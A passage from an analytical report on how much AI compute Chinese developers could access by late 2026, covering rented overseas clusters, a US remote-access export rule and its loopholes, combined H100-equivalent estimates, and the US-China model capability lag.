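| Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | $4.6 billion of imports | About 260,000 | Where the chips are and who uses them |

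The conversion uses the ratio of 2.5 H100e per B200 from Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. In general,

rented H100e = chips installed × H100e per chip × share rented to Chinese companies.

Each chip's rating is easier to establish than the number of chips in use. Reporters often learn of an order or a contract months before the chips start running, so a reported number can describe next year's capacity. A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, which provides a check. At about 2 kilowatts per B200, including cooling, Aolani's cluster needs around 72 megawatts, so a site with a 30-megawatt connection could run fewer than half of the chips.

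The share rented to Chinese companies is harder to find out, because operators rarely name their customers. Even a chip that a Chinese company is known to rent may not be available for training. ByteDance, for example, has hundreds of millions of users outside China and needs chips near them to recommend videos and answer requests.

The ByteDance and Tencent deals add up to at most about 128,000 H100e. If both clusters are running, that is a rough minimum for rented compute, since journalists have surely not found every contract.

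### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips, is the biggest and most disputed case. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. If that hardware had the same ratio of cost to computing power as in the Super Micro smuggling case, it would amount to about 260,000 H100 equivalents.

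Whether those purchases were legal depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, sellers have needed a licence to sell it the chips since November 2023. If not, it could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. C4ADS found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, which doesn't settle whether the parent is Chinese. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company, while Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

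The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed passed some of the Nvidia chips on to China. US officials suspect it did, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Megaspeed has said it follows the law. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own visits had found no sign of diversion, and later said it had located nearly all of the chips it couldn't find at first. Nvidia's inspections are useful evidence, but the company had a commercial interest in the result.

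A Megaspeed executive allegedly helped ship 240,000 banned chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the import figure of $4.6 billion. The Super Micro servers cost about $31,000 per chip, and at that price $4.6 billion buys fewer than 150,000 chips. Either many of the 240,000 came through other companies, or they were much cheaper models, or one of the figures is wrong.

Megaspeed also creates a risk of double counting. The allegations in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases imply that about 110,000 H100e of Megaspeed's chips went to China. If they are all true, only about 150,000 of the 260,000 H100e it imported could still be available for rent abroad, and adding the full 260,000 to an estimate of smuggled chips would count some of them twice.

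The case became a political scandal in November 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board said on 8 November it would investigate chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believe to be a Chinese spy. Stan identifies the executive as a former Megaspeed employee and says Huang admitted to an affair. Huang resigned on 12 November. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia gave no reason.

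The spying claim remains a reported suspicion, and Huang's resignation does not show where Megaspeed's chips are. The resignation changed the politics of export controls, however. Reuters reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) that Huang had pushed to keep access to the Chinese market and that lawmakers of both parties were now calling for tougher limits. Four days later, BIS released its rule on remote access.

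*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials had probably begun work on the rule earlier, since Wiley describes it as "long-awaited". The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that this had never happened with a BIS rule.

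### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to ship or transfer a chip if the supplier knows that a data centre will use it to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. It still doesn't define renting out a chip as an export.

1. Is the item covered? The rule applies to advanced AI chips and to servers that contain them.
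2. Does the data centre serve a restricted company? This means any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is one of those countries. Indirect access through a reseller also counts.
3. Does the computing power provided exceed 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP)?
4. Is the customer using the chips for a commercial recommender system, such as one that selects videos or products? If so, the rule exempts that use.

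The rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries, so it applies to Tencent's chips in Japan as well as ByteDance's in Malaysia. The summary in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers instead to data centres located in those countries.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings and running them together. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres, which operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. The buildings can be far apart if a fast digital link connects them.

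The rule also covers changes in who uses the chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and then starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and the government can add more countries. American-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet the reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. A cloud company such as Aolani would need a licence for new chips in Malaysia even if it gave up all its Chinese customers, while Microsoft would not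 need one under this part of the rule.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications for the data-centre licences case by case, so how much computing power the rule removes will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

BIS is also taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

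### What a data centre can do below the threshold

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, 300 B200s or 222 B300s. Three racks of 72 B300s each stay just below the threshold, and a fourth would exceed it. Because the B300's TPP reflects its very high 4-bit speed, 222 B300s do only about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 500 H100s. An operator would therefore get more training compute below the threshold from older chips.

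At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s do about 3×10^17 useful operations a second:

760 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0×10^17.

Dividing a model's training compute by this number gives the training time.

| Training run | Training compute | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | About 4 months |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | About 14 months |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | About 53 years |

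DeepSeek's own figures suggest a slightly longer time for V3. The company reported about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. That work would take 760 chips almost five months.

The longest training run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile is about nine months. In that time, a data centre at the threshold could supply 7×10^24 FLOP, about a seventieth of Grok 4's training compute. The threshold therefore rules out frontier training at any single site, but it still allows a run like DeepSeek V3's, which produced one of the best open models at the end of 2024. A developer with better methods could now get a stronger model from the same compute.

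A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. A 100-day training run of Grok 4's size would take 146,000 H100s, or more than 200 such sites. The sites would have to exchange results constantly over long distances, which is slow, and they might then count as linked. But small separate clusters work well for testing ideas, fine-tuning models and answering users' requests, and renting them for this work would free chips in China for one large training run.

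### The doubt over BIS's authority

BIS has the clearest authority over new shipments. It has long been able to restrict an export based on the buyer's intended use, and the remote-access rule uses the same method. BIS can also treat a change in a chip's use abroad as a transfer, because its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change of use or user.

Chips that were already serving Chinese customers before the rule are a harder case because their owners may not be shipping anything or changing how they use the chips. That may explain why BIS threatens those owners with restrictions on future exports instead of calling the existing service illegal. The threat is still serious for most operators, who will want newer chips and may need replacement parts. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. Companies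 that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have an obvious argument against penalties for past rentals.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then restrict rentals directly, without having to find a shipment or transfer.

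This matters most for chips in the United States, because a Chinese company that rents chips in a Texas data centre may not cause any export, since the chips never leave the country. The November rule's stated target is overseas data centres, so it probably doesn't cover such a rental. Tang and Tran say the Act is meant to give BIS authority over some remote access to chips in the United States.

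The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Act needs Senate approval and the president's signature. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Checking who uses the chips

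Customs officers can search for smuggled servers, but inspecting a rented chip does not reveal who is using it. The rule therefore relies on companies to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This can be hard. Years of press reports and a study of corporate records have not established who ultimately owns Megaspeed, and a small data-centre operator is unlikely to do better with a new customer in a few weeks.

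Resellers make the task harder. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in Singapore that rents from another in Japan, and the owner of the chips might know only its immediate customer. The rule covers indirect access, but a supplier violates it only if it acts with "knowledge". In US export law, that includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't ignore warning signs, but a well-designed shell company may not produce any.

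The exemption for recommender systems creates another loophole. ByteDance could truthfully say that it needs thousands of chips to recommend videos, then use some of them to train a language model at night. The operator can see how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange, but training a large recommender also keeps many chips busy. To tell the two apart reliably, the operator would probably need to see the customer's software or detailed logs, which customers have commercial reasons to keep private.

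BIS can make cheating riskier even if it can't inspect every job. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. A government that wants more data centres, such as Malaysia's, would then have its own reason to check them. C4ADS recommends verifying the end user after the sale as well as before it. This especially suits rentals, because an operator can change customers without moving any chips.

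### What to count now and in 2027

By early December, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short for any effect to show up in the number of rented chips. Operators have good reason to delay new contracts with Chinese customers until they know how BIS will handle applications. Nvidia's reported halt on AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries would also delay new clusters there, but it may be a response to smuggling rather than to this rule.

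Chinese developers also have a stronger reason to plan their next training runs in China, though ByteDance would find it hard to replace 90,000 H100e there. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips, Beijing will come under more pressure to admit the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The remote-access rule wouldn't prevent their import, since Nvidia shipped them under licences for China.

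An estimate for December 2026 should include rented chips in full, because existing customers can keep using them at least until the February deadline. A forecast for 2027 should cover at least two cases. If BIS refuses most applications and operators comply, each data centre or linked group can offer restricted companies no more than about 760 H100s for uses other than recommendation. If BIS grants most applications, Chinese developers could keep their existing clusters, and the rule would mainly slow the building of new ones.

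## Adding up the compute and converting it into training runs

By the end of 2026, Chinese developers will have access to about 4.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e), about a million of them rented abroad. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.4 million. A training run of Grok 4's size takes about 146,000 H100e for 100 days, so China as a whole would have enough for many such runs. It is much less clear how many any single company could do.

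### The combined estimate

The table separates the chips China already had at the end of 2025 from those it added in 2026. Both can contribute to a training run, but only the additions show how fast China's supply is growing. All figures are in H100e.

| Source | When acquired | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | By the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | By the end of 2025 | 560,000 | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |
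| Smuggled chips | By the end of 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Huawei chips | 2026 | 430,000 | 890,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Other Chinese-designed chips | 2026 | 110,000 | 220,000 | 550,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 2026 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 2026 | 190,000 | 480,000 | 880,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | In use in 2026 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | | 2,500,000 | 4,650,000 | 7,910,000 |

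In the middle case, China had 2.0 million H100e on its own soil at the end of 2025 and added 1.6 million in 2026.

The figures for the older legal and Chinese-designed chips come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to count every chip China had obtained. Nvidia's H20 and H800 make up almost three quarters of the legal imports. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 900,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips. Alibaba's T-Head is probably second, but its 470,000 chips are so slow that they amount to only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, so the low value for legal imports assumes that the oldest ones, the A100s and A800s, are no longer in use. This removes about 100,000 H100e.

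For smuggling up to 2025, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000, because Epoch AI has evidence from smuggling cases and Chinese dealers that many of the chips were the faster B200s. There is no published estimate for all of 2026, so the middle value repeats the 2025 median. The low value is the bottom of Epoch AI's 2025 range, and the high value is the amount that would reconcile Epoch AI's estimate with SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts.

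Huawei's low value is based on the assumptions that no Chinese or smuggled HBM went into this year's chips, that the stockpile was enough for only 150,000 910Cs, and that all 950PRs are the slower version. Its high value is McGuire's high case. For the other designers, the middle value is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei makes 80% of Chinese-designed compute, and the high value on Morgan Stanley's estimate of 62%.

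The low value for licensed H200s counts only the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. The high value assumes that every chip Nvidia sold under licence reached the mainland, including about 80,000 in the quarter to October at an assumed $30,000 each. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) puts the H200's China sales at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter reported in August. If that revenue was about $100 billion, those sales add at most another 30,000 chips or so.

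The estimate for rented chips is the hardest to check. ChinaTalk arrived at about a million H100e by simulating reported clusters and adding an allowance for undiscovered ones. The ByteDance and Tencent deals with Aolani and Datasection account for at most 128,000 of these. ChinaTalk's biggest uncertainty is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e and thinks the low end is much more likely. The 9 million is roughly everything that cloud companies could rent out after serving the American labs, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies use.

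### Avoiding double counting

Several of the published figures overlap.

- An Ascend chip made with smuggled HBM or TSMC dies counts once, as a finished chip. The parts don't count separately.
- SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts covers all restricted Nvidia chips in China, whatever year they arrived. Adding it to Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e would count the older ones twice.
- Megaspeed's chips are either in China or available for rent in Southeast Asia. As many as 110,000 H100e could appear under both headings.
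- The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are not in use, so the table leaves them out.
- In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a rented chip belongs to the cloud company. Anyone who adds it to China's compute has to subtract it from the owner's when calculating shares of the world total.

*Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, assumes that chips start working three months after they are sold. With that delay, if China's 2026 additions arrived evenly over the year, about 400,000 H100e would still be waiting for installation on 31 December and about 4.2 million would be in operation.

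### How uncertain the total is

Adding up all the low values and all the high values makes the range too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e has this problem. ChinaTalk calls it a 90% range, but its endpoints are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends.

If the errors are independent, a better method is to square each row's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. But some errors are correlated. If investigators detect less smuggling than Epoch AI assumes, the figures for both periods are too low, and the 2026 estimate for the other Chinese designers depends on the one for Huawei. Adding the distances within each of these pairs before squaring gives a range of about 3.6 to 6.4 million H100e. This range is still approximate because the low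 and high values come from different sources and not all of them are 90% limits.

ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from the demand side, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. It estimates that Chinese AI services use 237,000 H100e around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle about 45% of the time, so the services need 431,000 H100e. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment. Dividing the minimum by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e, the same as its count of chips.

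The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final step divides by a guessed 20%, which multiplies the result by five. The total would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, once in the 55% figure and again in the 20% figure.

A Chinese government speech, which a reader of ChinaTalk pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The table's total, for comparison, is 2.0 million H100e, or 1.4 million without the smuggled chips.

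### What happened to Grunewald's forecast

Erich Grunewald's *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* predicted that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% of these to be legally imported H200s and about 25% to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The forecast left out rented chips.

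At 8 bits, a B300 equals about 2.27 H100e. The next table converts the forecast and compares it with the middle estimates for 2026.

| Source | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | Forecast (H100e) | Current estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 437,000 | 40,000 |
| Huawei chips | 80,000 | 182,000 | 890,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | 109,000 | 480,000 |
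| Total | 320,000 | 728,000 | 1,410,000 |

The forecast wrongly assumed that Beijing would let in the H200s that Washington licensed. Replacing the 437,000 H200s with 40,000, and changing nothing else, reduces the forecast to 331,000 H100e, or about 146,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of Grunewald's range. A shortage of H200s doesn't seem to explain the lower number. If AsiaOne's figure of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, there were more than enough to meet the forecast.

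Even so, China probably gained more compute than Grunewald expected, because the current estimates for Huawei and for smuggling are more than four times as high as the forecast. Much of the difference for Huawei comes from the 950PR, which accounts for 379,000 H100e and is a poor choice for training. Without it, the current total would be about 1.0 million H100e, still above the forecast. The smuggling figure is only an assumption that 2026 was like 2025, so it can't prove the forecast wrong.

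### Shares of world compute

Companies had bought about 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Including those chips raises China's share to about 15%, or 3.0 million H100e.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Other American owners, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, add a few more percent. King gives about 80% for cloud providers based in the United States, but that figure seems to include a group of unidentified Nvidia customers, some of whom may be based elsewhere. Google alone held about 5 million H100e, more than the middle estimate of all the compute Chinese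 developers can use a year later.

China's share has probably fallen in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million H100e this year, which would bring the world total to more than 43 million. China's 4.65 million would be at most 11% of that.

These shares are for whole countries, but individual labs train the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers owned or rented at the end of 2025.

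| User | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had 6.1 million H100e, about twice as much as all Chinese companies, including those that only run recommendation systems or surveillance.

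The American figures are already out of date. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. If its capacity also triples, it will end the year with about 5.2 million H100e, more than the middle estimate for all of China. Anthropic's spending is growing faster, quadrupling each year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

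### Converting chips into training runs

The training compute that a group of chips can supply is

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

For chips measured in H100e, the peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With 40% utilisation and 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 146,000 H100e give

146,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 5×10^26 FLOP.

That is the size of Grok 4's run, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and developers have probably trained larger models since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, suggests 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, though this is unconfirmed. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

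| Training run | FLOP | H100e for 100 days | H100e for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 146,000 | 54,000 |
| Forum estimate for 2026 | 1.3×10^27 | 380,000 | 141,000 |
| Growth trend to July 2026 | 2.5×10^27 | 730,000 | 270,000 |

Utilisation changes these numbers a lot. At 15%, the most that Meituan's chips seem to have reached, a run of Grok 4's size would take 390,000 H100e for 100 days. Training in 8 bits could cut that number by up to half, but only on chips that support it, and the 910C does not.

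Dividing 4.65 million H100e by 146,000 suggests that China could train about 32 models of Grok 4's size at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counts how many GPT-4-sized runs a data centre could complete in a month. If GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, China's total would be enough for roughly 230 of these runs a month. Lee expects a single Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

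### Why one lab can use only a small part

No Chinese lab controls close to 4.65 million H100e. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes training by five major companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-related organisations. Many other companies and government agencies own chips but don't train large models.

Labs also use most of their chips for inference and experiments. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that share held in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute was available for final runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

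Suppose the best-supplied Chinese company had 15% of the national total, or about 700,000 H100e. If it divided this compute as OpenAI did, it would have fewer than 175,000 H100e for final training runs. That would be enough for one run of Grok 4's size every 100 days, but a run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP would take more than seven months.

Even those 175,000 H100e would not be in one place. Some might be H800s in Inner Mongolia, some 910Cs in another province and some B200s in Malaysia. Such a mixture is hard to use in a single run, so a company would usually choose its largest uniform cluster for a final run and use the rest for experiments or inference.

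ChinaTalk says Chinese companies probably can't use chips rented abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with them. This is a weak argument, because during training the chips mainly communicate with one another, not with engineers in China. The delay would matter only if a company tried to split a training run across clusters in different countries. Laws on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

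### How many frontier runs China can do

China can almost certainly train one model of Grok 4's size, since even the table's low total is 17 times what a 100-day run needs. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia, if complete, could train that model alone in about five months. A model of 1.3×10^27 FLOP would take the same cluster about 14 months, which is longer than Epoch AI considers worthwhile. For a model that size, a company would need a larger cluster than any with a published chip count, though the one in Johor may be big enough.

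It is unclear from the total how many such runs China can do or how often. In theory, running 32 at once would allow more than 100 a year. ChinaTalk's demand estimate implies far fewer. It puts all Chinese training at 298 million H100e-hours a year, which at 40% utilisation is about 4.2×10^26 FLOP, less than it took to train Grok 4. But ChinaTalk built that figure from DeepSeek V3's much smaller run, so the estimate may mainly reflect how Chinese labs trained two years ago.

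The compute used for experiments is just as hard to estimate. A company that used its best cluster for one final run would have to test new ideas on its remaining chips, and it might choose a smaller model to keep more chips free for research. To narrow the range, an analyst would need to know how many chips ByteDance, Alibaba and a few other companies each have in a single cluster, and what share of the year those clusters spend on training.

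## Working out what the compute gap means for the US lead

In late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best publicly available US models by roughly six to eight months. Published estimates range from under two months to nine months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of tests.

### How many months Chinese models trail

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, finds the US model that a new Chinese one matches, and counts the months between their releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a June model from Zhipu, now called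 Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that Chinese models have trailed US models on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that in 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. The top open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

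Those two figures can both be right because the frontier moves in jumps. At the average rate since September 2024, 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take seven months. But a model may match one that came out four months ago, just before a jump, and still be many points behind the newest. Reporting the gap only in months misses this.

Cybersecurity results vary more. Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic found it close to its own Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which are programs that attack a software flaw (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, concluded that nobody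 can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. That conclusion is a little too strong, because Mythos Preview dates from April and a model that fully matched it in August would still have been four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on a broader set of cyber tests.

| Measure | Chinese model | US model it matches | Lag |
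|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) or Opus 4.6, depending on the task | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | – | 6–7 months |
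| Epoch AI, ECI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | – | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | – | 4 months on average |

The newest evidence suggests that the gap grew in the autumn. On 8 December, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, scored the best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Artificial Analysis revised its index between those dates, giving more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks for AI agents, so the change in the gap is not a reliable measure of how much ground China lost. A more useful comparison covers little more than a month, in which the best US score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. In late November, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat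 as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. One strong Chinese release could still reverse much of the gap's recent growth.

### Why some comparisons show almost no gap

Several widely quoted figures make the US and China look nearly equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

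CAISI's method shows why such percentages mislead. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

and it reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves 90% of an easy test, GPT-5.5 should solve 99%, which looks like a small difference. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve 93%.

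The same thing happens with real tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI has never published PortBench, so developers can't train for it.

Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched US models that were only two months old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks in July, and its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of them and the older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). CAISI is part of the US government and so isn't neutral, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

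### Models the public can't use

All these lags are measured from release dates, but US developers sometimes keep a finished model private for months. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and estimated the gap at under two months. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it. Measured that way, the true gap was about six months.

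Chinese developers may hold back models too, but they have had less reason to, since most of them rely on open releases to win users. Adding the difference between the two sides' delays to the public lag gives a rough estimate of the real lag, though outsiders seldom learn how long the delays are. If US developers hold back their best model for three months and Chinese developers for one, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of nine.

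### Why a tenfold compute gap can mean a lag of months

Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs for a given capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. Meanwhile the compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Together, the two trends multiply the leader's "effective compute" by about 15 every year. A developer with the same methods but k times less compute therefore trails by

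lag in years = ln k / ln 15.

| Compute gap (k) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 5 | 7 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 30 | 15 months |
| 100 | 20 months |

The leader advances so quickly that even a hundredfold compute disadvantage amounts to a lag of less than two years. This is a simplification, because both growth rates are uncertain and some methods help only at large scale.

Chinese developers have done better than the formula predicts. The next table gives the training compute and ECI scores of some well-known models, both from Epoch AI's data.

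| Model | Release of this version | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| DeepSeek V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 137 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 FLOP | 145 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 FLOP | 145 |

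Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much training compute as the Qwen model from the same month and scored 2 points higher, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 used 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher, a gap of about four months' progress. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even if they are several times too high, the Chinese models scored closer to the US models than the difference in compute would suggest. GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far less compute, so the size of the training run doesn't determine how US developers rank either.

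Diminishing returns are part of the explanation. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the error by only about 11%. A small reduction in error can still make a big difference on hard tasks.

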